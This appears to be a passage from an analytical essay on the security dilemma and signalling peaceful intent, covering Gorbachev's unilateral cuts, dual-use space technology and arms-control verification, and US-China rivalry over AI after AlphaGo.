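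According to his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid, which America could not let bother it, or faking fear to intimidate America, and that he should carry on either way. Reagan took a softer view in his diary. A week after the exercise, he wrote that the Soviets were "paranoid" about an attack and that his government should tell them it had no such plans. In June 1984, after reading a CIA summary of Soviet war preparations, he called it "really scary". Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, a review of Miles's work, points out that Reagan's belief in the scare helped persuade him to seek a steadier relationship with Moscow, whether or not the scare had happened. But McFarlane insisted that the change of policy had been planned all along.

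### Osgood's small steps and the test moratorium

Reagan wanted to tell the Soviets that he meant no harm, but an aggressor would have told them the same. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood had suggested a way to show peaceful intent through actions. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries each out on schedule, even if the other has promised nothing in return. It invites the rival to respond in kind, makes each step easy to check, and takes larger steps if the rival reciprocates. If the rival takes advantage, it resists firmly and then resumes the conciliatory steps. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate, which Osgood thought made the risk bearable.

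President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. Within two months the Americans, the British and the Soviets had signed a treaty banning such tests. Some social scientists took this as a success for Osgood's method, although the three governments had been negotiating about tests for years.

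In July 1985, four months after taking office, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration called it propaganda. American officials said the Soviets had just finished a round of tests and could easily pause, the United States needed to test its own weapons, and nobody could be sure of detecting a small Soviet explosion. Gorbachev extended the halt several times, and in 1986 let American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The United States kept testing, and in February 1987 the Soviets resumed.

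Washington's initial dismissal was reasonable, because an expansionist gives up almost nothing by pausing after a finished round of tests and can resume whenever he likes. It became less reasonable with time. By 1987 the Soviet Union had gone a year and a half without testing while the United States continued, and it had allowed foreigners to check that it was keeping its word. This shows a weakness in Osgood's method that he did not solve. He wanted the early steps to be small so that they would be safe, but an expansionist would also take small, safe steps.

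### How large a cut has to be

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this problem as a game in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). Two states meet twice, and each doubts whether the other is a security seeker. In the first round they risk only part of what is at stake, so each can show which type it is before the larger second round. The first move has to fall within the narrow range described earlier, where it gives up more than an expansionist would accept but is not too risky for a security seeker.

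A simplified example shows where the two limits come from. Suppose a state can withdraw tank divisions from a border and thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is hostile. If the rival is peaceful and the cut persuades it, the rival relaxes, which is worth 10 points to a security seeker and 15 to an expansionist, who can gain more from a relaxed neighbour. If the rival is hostile, it exploits the gap, and the state loses 5 points for each division it withdrew. An expansionist also loses 2 points per division withdrawn, whether or not the rival is hostile, because it had planned to use them.

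A security seeker expects to gain 80% of 10, or 8 points, and to lose 20% of 5, or 1 point, for each division it withdraws. It will therefore withdraw up to eight divisions. An expansionist expects to gain 12 points but lose 3 for each division, so it stops at four.

| Divisions withdrawn | Security seeker's expected gain | Expansionist's expected gain | What the cut reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +6 | +6 | Nothing, since both types would do it |
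| 6 | +2 | −6 | That the sender is a security seeker |
| 9 | −1 | −15 | Nothing, since neither type would do it |

The gains in the table assume that the cut persuades a peaceful rival. A cut of two divisions would not persuade the rival once it realized that an expansionist would make the same cut.

The kind of forces a state gives up matters as much as the number. If an expansionist had no special use for the divisions, it would lose only 1 point on each, as a security seeker does, and would give up as many as twelve. It would then match any cut a security seeker would be willing to make. In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, more than twice as many as Gorbachev later offered. The U.S. Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs. He believed Moscow was moving its strength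 from soldiers to factories and missiles, so the cut would not weaken it.

### Six tank divisions

On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 men, about a tenth, within two years, and he asked for nothing in return. By 1991 it would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. Soviet forces in those three countries would lose 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. Including cuts in the European part of the Soviet Union, the total reduction would be 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

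The forces Gorbachev promised to withdraw were better evidence of his intentions than the size of the cut. They included divisions in East Germany that would have led an invasion, as well as the assault troops and river-crossing equipment that an advance into West Germany would have needed. These were among the forces an expansionist would least want to lose. An expansionist might have accepted the reduction in tanks, since the Warsaw Pact would still have had two and a half times as many as NATO. By NATO's own count, the Pact had about 51,500 tanks in Europe before the cut and NATO had 16,400.

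Gorbachev's troop cut surprised the people whose job was to predict Soviet policy. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, told a Senate committee that if his office had forecast the cut a week earlier, people would have called the forecast crazy. They thought the kind of Soviet government they knew would hardly ever make such a cut, so it should have been very strong evidence that they were now dealing with a different kind of government.

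Western leaders did not all draw that conclusion, or draw it at the same time. Margaret Thatcher said in 1984, before Gorbachev took power, that she could do business with him, and in November 1988, a few weeks before his speech, that the Cold War was over. George Bush ordered a policy review after becoming president in January 1989. His national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, suggested that Gorbachev might be using a peace offensive to divide the Western allies. In May, Bush offered to move "beyond containment" but asked the Soviet Union to do more first, including granting freedom to eastern Europe.

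| Soviet step | When | American response |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to nuclear tests | August 1985 to February 1987 | Called it propaganda and kept testing |
| Treaty to scrap intermediate-range missiles: 1,846 Soviet, 846 American | December 1987 | The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 |
| Withdrawal from Afghanistan | May 1988 to February 1989 | Reagan said in Moscow that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era |
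| Troop and tank cuts | Announced December 1988 | Bush ordered a review, then asked for more |
| No force to save communist governments in eastern Europe | Autumn 1989 | Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December and promised to support his reforms |

Reassurance has to overcome this kind of suspicion. Jervis notes that even governments willing to repay a genuine concession are likely to suspect that a friendly gesture is meant to make them lower their guard. The steps that were hardest to reverse did the most to overcome the suspicion. Gorbachev could easily resume nuclear tests, and he did. But he could not easily replace the missiles he had destroyed in front of American inspectors, and he could not regain control of Poland, Hungary or East Germany without a war.

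### What the signal cost the sender

Evan Montgomery doubts that states can often do this. In *Breaking Out of the Security Dilemma* (2006), he argues that a military concession large enough to prove good intentions usually exposes a state to attack, while a safe concession proves little. Suppose, in the example above, that attack is so much easier than defence that a state facing a hostile rival loses 20 points for each missing division instead of 5. A security seeker now loses 4 points on average for each division, and an expansionist loses 6. Both stop at two, so a rival can't tell them apart by their cuts.

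More mistrust has a similar effect. If the sender again loses 5 points for each missing division, but thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is hostile, a security seeker will cut at most two divisions and an expansionist about 1.7. If the sender puts that chance above 80%, there is no cut that only a security seeker would make, so states are least able to reassure each other when mistrust is high and they most need to.

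One reply to Montgomery is that Gorbachev ran little risk of invasion. He still had about 10,000 strategic nuclear warheads, so even a hostile NATO could not have exploited the withdrawal of his tanks. Nuclear weapons kept the risk of withdrawing each division low, as Osgood had hoped. This reply works for the Soviet Union in 1988, but only because it had a form of protection that most states lack. The reply fails for Germany in 1909, because the fleet that frightened the British was also the only thing Tirpitz thought could deter them.

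Another reply to Montgomery's argument is that a state can cut forces whose loss weakens its offence more than its defence, as Gorbachev did with his bridging units. The argument is strongest when no such forces exist or when observers cannot tell them apart from other forces.

Gorbachev's signals weakened the Soviet Union in a way he had not planned. Soviet troops in eastern Europe faced NATO, but they also kept communist governments in power. Once Moscow made clear it would not use them for this, those governments fell one after another in the second half of 1989. In July 1990 Gorbachev accepted that a united Germany could belong to NATO, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union was gone. The West did not invade anyone, yet a Soviet general could fairly say that reassurance had exposed his country to the loss of everything it had won in 1945. Jervis describes historians who go further and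 argue that the United States never reciprocated Gorbachev's concessions and simply demanded more until nothing was left. In 1907 Crowe had complained that Germany treated Britain in much the same way.

### Reassurance or bankruptcy

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000/01), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth offer a simpler explanation for Gorbachev's troop cuts. They argue that he could no longer pay for his forces, and that any sensible Soviet leader would sooner or later have done something similar. The Soviet economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and by the estimates they cite, defence took about 15 to 20% of national output, around three times the American share. Western companies had begun to spread production and research across borders, and the Soviet Union was shut out of the gains. Brooks and Wohlforth found that many of Gorbachev's conservative critics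 also accepted the need to cut back.

If that is right, the cuts were also weaker evidence of good intentions. Suppose Western officials initially saw a 50% chance that the Soviet Union was expansionist, and that a security-seeking state would make such cuts 60% of the time. If an expansionist state would make them only 6% of the time, the chance that Moscow was expansionist falls to about 9%. If economic strain would drive an expansionist state to make them 40% of the time, the chance falls only to 40%. Some of Bush's advisers reasoned this way in early 1989, fearing that Gorbachev wanted a breathing space and that a reformed Soviet economy would later pay for a more dangerous army.

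Robert English replied in 2002, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, that Soviet decline did not dictate Gorbachev's response. He argued that Soviet leaders could have muddled through for years, or cut costs while holding on to eastern Europe, and that Gorbachev chose differently because he had absorbed the ideas of reform-minded Soviet scholars, who no longer saw the West as a mortal enemy. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that they had never claimed decline determined every detail, and that the new ideas won support largely because the old policy was becoming unaffordable.

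A government that is only short of money has good reason to demand something in return for its concessions, but Gorbachev gave some of the largest away. Economic strain can explain why he wanted fewer tanks, but it doesn't explain as well why he let East Germany go, since East Germany was one of his most valuable bargaining chips. Western opinion changed most in response to the steps that a poor but ambitious power would have been least likely to take.

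Soviet weakness alone, whatever Soviet intentions were, does not easily explain why Western leaders relaxed. The Soviet Union's ability to destroy the United States hardly changed between 1985 and 1990, and it had about as many strategic warheads at the Malta meeting as when Reagan dismissed the test moratorium. By then Bush was prepared to help Gorbachev's reforms succeed, which would have made little sense if he had still expected a stronger Soviet Union to be more dangerous.

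## Expansion into space: shuttles, service satellites and asteroid deflection

Gorbachev's troop cuts reassured the West partly because observers could tell assault units from garrisons, but much of what countries do in space is harder to interpret. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also break it, and a country that learns to deflect an asteroid from Earth also learns something about how to steer one towards it. A government can therefore alarm its rivals by expanding into space for science or profit, even if it doesn't mean to arm.

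### The Space Shuttle and Buran

The United States began developing the Space Shuttle in 1972, promising that a reusable spacecraft would make it cheaper to reach orbit. NASA, the civilian space agency, talked of 60 flights a year. Yuri Mozzhorin, who ran the leading Soviet space research institute, recalled in an interview quoted in The Space Review's *Target Moscow (part 2)* that the Americans had been putting less than 150 tons a year into orbit and now planned to launch 1,770. They had been bringing nothing back and now planned to return 820 tons. His institute calculated that the shuttle would save no money, so he concluded that it "clearly had a focused military goal". His staff guessed that the Americans wanted to test laser and particle-beam weapons in orbit and bring them home for adjustment.

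In 1976, two Moscow mathematicians, Dmitry Okhotsimsky and Yuri Sikharulidze, concluded that a US space shuttle could dive into the atmosphere, release a nuclear bomb that would hit Moscow three to four minutes later, climb out again and fly home. According to The Space Review's *Target Moscow*, they got there by ruling out other uses. The shuttle's own body made up about two thirds of the mass that reached orbit, so a throwaway rocket of the same size could carry three times the cargo. The shuttle also manoeuvred poorly in orbit. Its one advantage was that it could glide about 2,000 km to the side of its path on the way down, which would let it land back at its planned California base, Vandenberg, after a single orbit. The Pentagon, not NASA, had asked for this ability. The mathematicians believed that every flight from Vandenberg would cross eastern Europe or the Soviet Union on its first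 orbit, and would arrive from the south, while most Soviet early-warning systems faced north.

The shuttle could not have bombed Moscow during re-entry, because its cargo doors were on top and could not open then. A mistranslation had also led the Soviets to believe that the Pentagon would be the shuttle's main user, when it was only expected to be an important one. The two published mission plans that Soviet mathematicians took as confirmation followed routes chosen to avoid Soviet territory. The plans did have a military purpose, and Day points out in *Nuking Moscow with a Space Shuttle* that one of them called for bringing back a cargo with exactly the mass of a secret American spy satellite. The Soviets had correctly seen that the shuttle had military customers but misjudged what those customers wanted it for.

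The mathematicians were also right about the money, since the shuttle never became cheap. A hidden military purpose could explain the false cost claims, but so could ordinary optimism. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the shuttle is a disguised weapon, and is sure that a disguised weapon would come with false cost claims. If only 10% of honest civilian programmes get their costs this wrong, the false claims raise the chance of a weapon to 91%. If 70% do, the chance rises only to 59%. The mathematicians reasoned as if the 10% figure were right. They already took American hostility for granted, and their own country had no separate civilian space agency.

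The Soviet leadership approved its shuttle, Buran, by a decree of 17 February 1976. The first version of the bombing study dates from 26 February, and the institute's director signed it on 24 March. The study therefore cannot have persuaded Leonid Brezhnev to build Buran, though many accounts say it did, including the memoirs of a chief designer of the shuttle. The historian Asif Siddiqi thinks officials used the study to strengthen commitment to a choice they had already made.

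The decree leaves little doubt that fear of the shuttle played a part. Its first stated aim was to counter the "likely adversary" and its military use of space, and it specified a cargo of 30 tons, almost the same as the American design. Rivalry for its own sake probably played a part too. In June 1974 six Soviet institutes had found that such a craft made little economic sense for the Soviet Union, but it went ahead to keep level with the United States. Historians cannot easily separate the two motives, because most of the evidence comes from the memoirs of people who worked on the project. The designer of Buran's airframe called the bombing study "nonsense", and the people who wrote it gained seats on the council that oversaw the programme. Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988, and the programme ended in 1992.

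American officials knew that shuttle flights could frighten Moscow. In 1978 government auditors wanted to save money by launching every shuttle from Florida. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, defended the California base because flights heading north from Florida over the Soviet Union would resemble missile launches. That same base had convinced the two mathematicians that the shuttle was a bomber.

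More openness might not have helped, since the mathematicians had used published American plans and dismissed the civilian missions as "good cover". Inspecting every cargo before launch might have reassured the Soviets, but the United States could hardly show them its spy satellites.

### Detection and disclosure

Negotiators face this difficulty with many technologies. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how it affects arms control. An agreement to limit weapons must give each side enough information to catch the other cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn secrets their own government could exploit. Almost all technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so Vaynman and Volpe looked for what makes the problem better or worse and identified two features.

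One is Jervis's distinguishability, applied here to military and civilian uses. They judge it by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter has, while a dangerous microbe may look the same in a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory.
- **Development.** Some weapons need their own designs and factories. Others come off the same production line as civilian goods.
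- **Deployment.** By the 1970s the Soviets kept missiles in remote underground silos and launched spacecraft from open pads at well-known sites.
- **Speed of conversion.** The longer it takes to turn a civilian machine into a weapon, the more time rivals have to notice.

Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect. The other feature, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology and how cheap it is to spread. Inspecting a technology with only a few uses reveals little else. If the technology is everywhere, a visit to check one limit can expose many other military and commercial secrets, which makes inspection more dangerous to allow.

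Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed character over time, so the 24 technologies make up 29 cases.

| Civilian and military uses | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | What happened to arms control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Few technical obstacles, and agreements followed |
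| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, checked by spying or limited inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements on three, narrow in scope or with intrusive inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Drones, cyber weapons, space technology since 1970 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with serious problems of verification |

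They call the last group the "dead zone", and expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. The middle groups show how governments cope with one difficulty at a time. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors, because intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needs inspectors, because a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. Inspectors at a reactor learn almost nothing about tanks or aircraft, but West Germany feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. It still accepted inspection, partly to show Moscow that it was not building a bomb.

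The scheme has weak points, since Vaynman and Volpe scored each technology themselves and describe five of the 29 cases as neutral because other causes could explain what happened. They left out weapon components, such as semiconductors. Most of these would count as dead-zone technologies that no treaty limits, but governments have hardly tried to limit them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is.

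Rockets are a better test, because their political setting changed less than the technology did. When the superpowers discussed freezing their missile forces in 1964, the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans wanted inspectors at both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket looked different and stood in different places. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit their missiles. Better spy satellites also helped, but American intelligence reports of the time attributed the improvement to changes in the rockets.

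Volpe had earlier argued, in work on 3D printing and nuclear programmes, that competition is likely when rivals cannot tell civilian investment from military investment and the technology also makes weapons easier or faster to build. This can be consistent with the rifle example, in which a purchase that harmless and dangerous families make equally often is no evidence of intent. A rival may think no worse of its neighbour's motives and still fear how little time it would have to respond if they changed. Volpe offers these ideas as hypotheses, and he thinks technology can also have the opposite effect. Digital factories, for example, could keep records that let an honest country prove what it had made.

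### Why the anti-satellite talks failed

Early satellites did one job each, and American analysts could usually work out what it was from a satellite's orbit and radio signals. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but includes no arrangements for inspecting satellites. The Americans thought they could detect any violation large enough to matter.

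In the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre, dock and stay in orbit for years. Armies came to depend on satellites to find targets and guide weapons, and businesses began to use them too. In American-Soviet talks in 1978 and 1979 on banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the shuttle. The Americans replied that they would not use it as a weapon, but could not find a way to prove it. The Americans in turn worried that weapons might be hidden on Soviet satellites. The two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979, but the anti-satellite talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan soured relations that December.

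The failures of the 1980s have a rival explanation. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that letting the Soviets examine American space systems would risk secrets. Vaynman and Volpe quote this as direct evidence for their dual-use theory. But Bateman (2024), in *An Author Responds to a Review of His Book*, says that Reagan was willing to trade away his anti-satellite weapons until advisers explained that a deal would obstruct missile-defence interceptors in space. If so, the verification problem would have been a convenient public reason to refuse. Bateman's account can't explain why the talks failed under President Carter, before Reagan's missile-defence programme existed, so dual use looks like the better explanation for the 1970s and only a partial one for the 1980s.

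### Satellites that approach other satellites

Companies and governments now want spacecraft that can inspect, refuel and repair satellites or remove debris. In 2018 and 2019 RemoveDEBRIS, a British demonstration craft, tested a net, a small harpoon and a large sail meant to drag objects down into the atmosphere. A net designed for dead satellites can also capture working ones. The United States, Russia and China have all flown satellites close to other objects since the early 2000s, and outsiders have struggled to tell whether the purpose was civil or military.

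In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 docked with a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way of working ones. China had described Shijian-21 as a test of ways to reduce debris, while the head of US Space Command told Congress that the towing showed a potential dual-use capability. Both descriptions were accurate, and China would have wanted the satellite whether its intentions were harmless or hostile. In March 2025 General Michael Guetlein, who later took charge of Golden Dome, said that five Chinese objects had been practising "dogfighting in space". This gave Americans more reason for suspicion than the towing had, because repair work rarely requires several satellites to circle one another in formation.

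Some close approaches that cause alarm are ordinary traffic. In December 2021 China complained that two satellites of the American company SpaceX had passed too close to its space station that year. The United States answered that neither pass had met its threshold for an emergency warning. As Issues in Science and Technology's *An Inflection Point for Space* notes, space has no universally agreed traffic rules, so neither government could point to a rule that SpaceX had kept or broken. SpaceX runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access. With that many in orbit, some close passes are likely to happen by chance, so a pass is weak evidence of a threat.

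In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites with a missile, leaving at least 1,500 pieces of debris. Tests like this increase demand for machines that clear debris, which could also be used as weapons.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they own, because other countries can observe actions without inspecting the inside of a satellite. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of missiles against satellites. Such tests scatter debris that other countries can see. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China against. A similar rule could forbid spacecraft to approach another country's satellite without its consent. Repair companies would lose little, since their customers invite them, and observers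 would have reason to suspect an uninvited approach. But an attacker could follow the rule until the day of the attack, and the rule would not slow the conversion of a repair craft into a weapon, which takes only a command.

### Asteroids and colonies

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that the danger grows the further people go into space. He thinks using space as a route for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely, and that colonies on other worlds would create new threats. He expects colonies to develop separate identities and come into conflict with Earth. They would also know how to move asteroids, because their economies would depend on it. Weapons launched from Earth would have to escape its strong gravity, which would pull a colony's weapons in. Earth's government might then become a tyranny to defend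 itself. Deudney compares a Mars colony to "the first cancer cell" in a body and would put off colonies for at least several centuries.

A country with nuclear missiles has no use for asteroids as weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* lists six drawbacks: an asteroid is indiscriminate, hard to obtain when needed, usable only once, hard to hide, open to being pushed off course again, and slow. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, one would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. Earth moves through its own width in about seven minutes, so a defender could turn a direct hit into a miss by delaying the asteroid that long. An attacker would have to get the path and timing right, then keep them right despite others' attempts to deflect the asteroid. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, another version of the same analysis,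 cites the RAND Corporation's estimate that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could find rocks with the force of nuclear weapons, but would then need months more to deliver one.

This rules out asteroid weapons between countries on Earth, which Deudney himself regards as the less plausible case. He calls the danger "more plausible after successful colonization", when an attacker would not have to live on the planet it hit. The critics answer that a civilisation able to redirect asteroids would have better weapons, such as powerful light-speed beams. That weakens his example more than his argument, because better weapons make matters worse if Mars and Earth distrust each other, and the beams would probably share parts with civilian power stations. Founders Pledge also points out that his scenario requires colonists who want to destroy a whole world, whereas they might instead ally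 with some countries on Earth against others. His case depends more on how colonies would feel about Earth, which nobody has evidence about, than on which weapons they would have.

If two rivals both built machines for moving asteroids, neither could tell whether the other's were meant for defence or attack, but the defender would usually have the advantage. In Jervis's scheme, this is the mild form of the security dilemma.

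A second group of critics compares the risks of settling space with the risks of staying on Earth. The Space Review's *Not so dark skies* criticizes Deudney for never making this comparison, and lists five dangers that could wipe out people who live only on Earth: a large asteroid, a supervolcano, nuclear war, a pandemic and runaway technology. If there were settlements in space, most of these would be catastrophes rather than extinctions, because the settlers could usually repopulate the planet. The reviewer also doubts that outside threats produce tyranny, since North and South Korea faced much the same situation and only the North remained totalitarian.

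The argument for settling space as a refuge is sound if the settlements can survive without Earth. But the reviewer expects nuclear war or a pandemic within years or decades, and the first settlement only after many decades. On that timeline, settlement would do nothing about the most urgent dangers, and a colony that still depended on Earth for spare parts would die with it. Deudney also accepts that humanity must leave Earth eventually, so the disagreement is largely about when. Waiting does little harm if humanity will still be able to leave in 300 years. If it might not be, his plan is also risky. He gives no figures that would allow a comparison, and the reviewer gives none for the benefits.

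Both sides want to keep asteroid defence. Deudney proposes that the main space powers run it together and agree, with checks, not to build the capability alone. Founders Pledge suggests smaller steps, such as sharing the exact path of any planned deflection. NASA's first test, in 2022, already took some steps in this direction. It rammed a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, which changed the small one's orbit without endangering Earth, and astronomers in other countries could check the result with their own telescopes. An asteroid on a new course gives months or years of warning, whereas a repair satellite next to its target may give minutes.

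## AlphaGo, China's AI plan and American chip controls

AlphaGo was a computer program that could only play the board game Go. It was built by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, and in May 2017 it beat the world champion, Ke Jie of China. Chinese military writers took the matches as a warning about future war. Over the next few years, a Chinese development plan alarmed the American government and an American trade rule alarmed the Chinese government, although each government had addressed its document to its own side.

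| Date | Move | Intended audience | How the other side read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | AlphaGo's victories | Go players, AI researchers, the public | A preview of machine-assisted command, and a sign of American power |
| July 2017 | China's AI plan | Chinese ministries and provincial governments | A bid to dominate AI |
| October 2022 | American limits on chip exports | American exporters | An attempt to hold back China's economy |

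### What Chinese officers saw in a board game

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), usually learns about modern war by studying other countries' wars. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) notes that this time it was learning from a game, with senior officers holding seminars on AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In a later paper for the Hoover Institution, Kania reports that the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo's victory as proof of what AI could do for command, war-gaming and decision-making.

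Part of this inference was sound. AlphaGo used one neural network to judge how good a position was and another to suggest moves, and a commander's staff also has to judge positions and compare moves. But both Go players see the whole board, the rules never change, and a program can play any number of practice games against itself. Commanders in war have none of these advantages. Some Chinese writers were also wary, and two warned in 2022 that military reforms based on a vague idea of AI could do harm.

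In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, a 2025 dissertation, Xiao found that Chinese military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power. They regarded the private company's abilities as an extension of the US government's, even though its laboratory was in Britain.

To measure the effect, Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining unaffected cases so that their combined trend matches the affected case's trend before the event. After AlphaGo, the PLA published significantly more about military AI than the method predicted. This is the best evidence for any link in the chain, though it concerns what officers wrote, not what the army built. The measured effect could also include the influence of anything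 else that drew Chinese officers to AI in 2016.

Another influence was the Third Offset, a strategy for regaining a military lead with new technology, including AI, which the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced in late 2014. American leaders adopted it because they thought China and Russia were catching up, and Chinese strategists then read it as an attempt to widen the gap again. This exchange was already under way when AlphaGo appeared.

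Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Almost all of them appeared after 2014. Ninety mention the United States, and the articles name it more often than all other countries combined. The most cited article is about AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, wrote elsewhere that a country that fell behind in AI might never recover, because "war may not give you time to catch up."

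Zeng found that these writers were anxious. Many Americans believed that China was winning an AI race, while the Chinese articles were mostly about narrowing the gap, and some writers thought China also trailed Israel and Russia. The sample is limited because the articles are public and do not state official policy, and people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Some also had an interest in alarming their readers, such as the employee of a state-owned defence electronics company who wrote one of the most urgent calls to catch up.

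### A cabinet document and its foreign readers

Sixteen months after the match with Lee, China's cabinet, the State Council, published *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan opens with a notice telling provincial governments, ministries and other bodies under central control to implement it carefully. It set targets for the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, when China should be "the world's primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

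China's AI plan could alarm a foreign reader. In it, the State Council called AI a new focus of international competition, sought a first-mover advantage for China, and said that AI should strengthen national defence. But the plan also covers ageing, health care, pensions and pollution, and in it the State Council acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and major original results. The government was also open about the plan with foreigners. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), an English-language report by the state news agency, a vice-minister presented the plan as a step towards making China a global leader in science and technology.

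Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese policy, thought China's AI plan was an ordinary piece of central planning. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), he compared it to a list for Santa, with many wishes and few methods, and said some phrases were there only to placate rival departments. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster added that the science ministry was losing influence and had tied its other programmes to AI. Creemers expected the government to spend real money on the plan, but he thought it was mainly about China's own problems and that seeing it merely as a scheme for world domination was a mistake.

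If Creemers is right, the plan's grand language reveals little about motives. As with the Marrs and the rifle, its weight as evidence depends on how often a harmless government would have done the same thing. Chinese ministries produce such plans routinely, and had issued one for manufacturing in 2015, one for AI in May 2016 and one for science in August 2016. The military passages were not distinctive either, because the United States had published its own AI research strategy in October 2016 and already made AI central to the Third Offset.

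AlphaGo probably explains the plan's timing and high rank better than its existence. Kania says that worry about the Western AI that AlphaGo had demonstrated prompted strong state support "to some extent". Zeng points to a different American source, two White House reports from 2016, whose aims and recommendations the Chinese plan closely resembles. This is fairly good evidence of copying. But the head of the Chinese internet company Baidu had been lobbying for a national AI programme since 2015, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the plan to a wider strategy of finding new sources of economic growth.

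Many American readers saw China's AI plan as a bid for supremacy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing an AI race began when the plan was published. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) concluded that China aspired to surpass the United States, but cautioned that the PLA had no formal AI strategy and that its officers probably disagreed with one another. Later writers dropped these cautions. An American paper on defence contracting, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025), calls AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment" and says that China has since shown its intent to pursue "AI dominance". The State Council's plan aims for "world-leading levels" by 2030, which several countries could reach at once.

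### Why the chip rule covered a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Companies need such chips to train advanced AI models. The department said China's military was using supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The following month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the United States was not trying to cut its economy off from China's.

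Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains why a rule with a military purpose applied to civilians. Since the 1990s the United States had generally approved sales of dual-use goods to Chinese civilian buyers and refused those that would directly and significantly help the PLA. This policy worked only as long as officials could tell civilian buyers from military ones. Vaynman and Volpe had attributed the difficulty of telling them apart to the technology itself. Kot argues that it also depends on the country, because a chip is harder to classify where the state can direct private companies and civilian and military industry are closely connected.

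China calls its policy of linking civilian and military research "military-civil fusion". Its 2017 AI plan called for civilian and military researchers to share resources and adapt each other's results. Baidu set up a laboratory for command and control technology with a research institute of a state-owned defence company, and Tsinghua University began building a military AI laboratory with support from the PLA's high command. American officials could not easily assume that chips for Baidu or Tsinghua would stay in civilian use.

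To see how military-civil fusion affects an export rule, suppose Chinese companies order 1,000 batches of chips and 50 will end up with the military. If all 50 go to known defence companies, the United States can refuse those companies and harm nobody else. If officials can't tell which orders are headed to the military, they have to refuse about 900 to stop 45 of the 50, and about 855 of the refused orders are harmless.

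China's military-civil fusion may have looked more effective from Washington than it was. Kania warned in 2017 that moving advances from civilian to military use would not be straightforward. But the connection between civilian AI and the PLA was real. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA draws on civilian AI. *China's Military AI Wish List*, also from CSET at Georgetown University, reports evidence that the PLA is seeking advanced American-designed chips.

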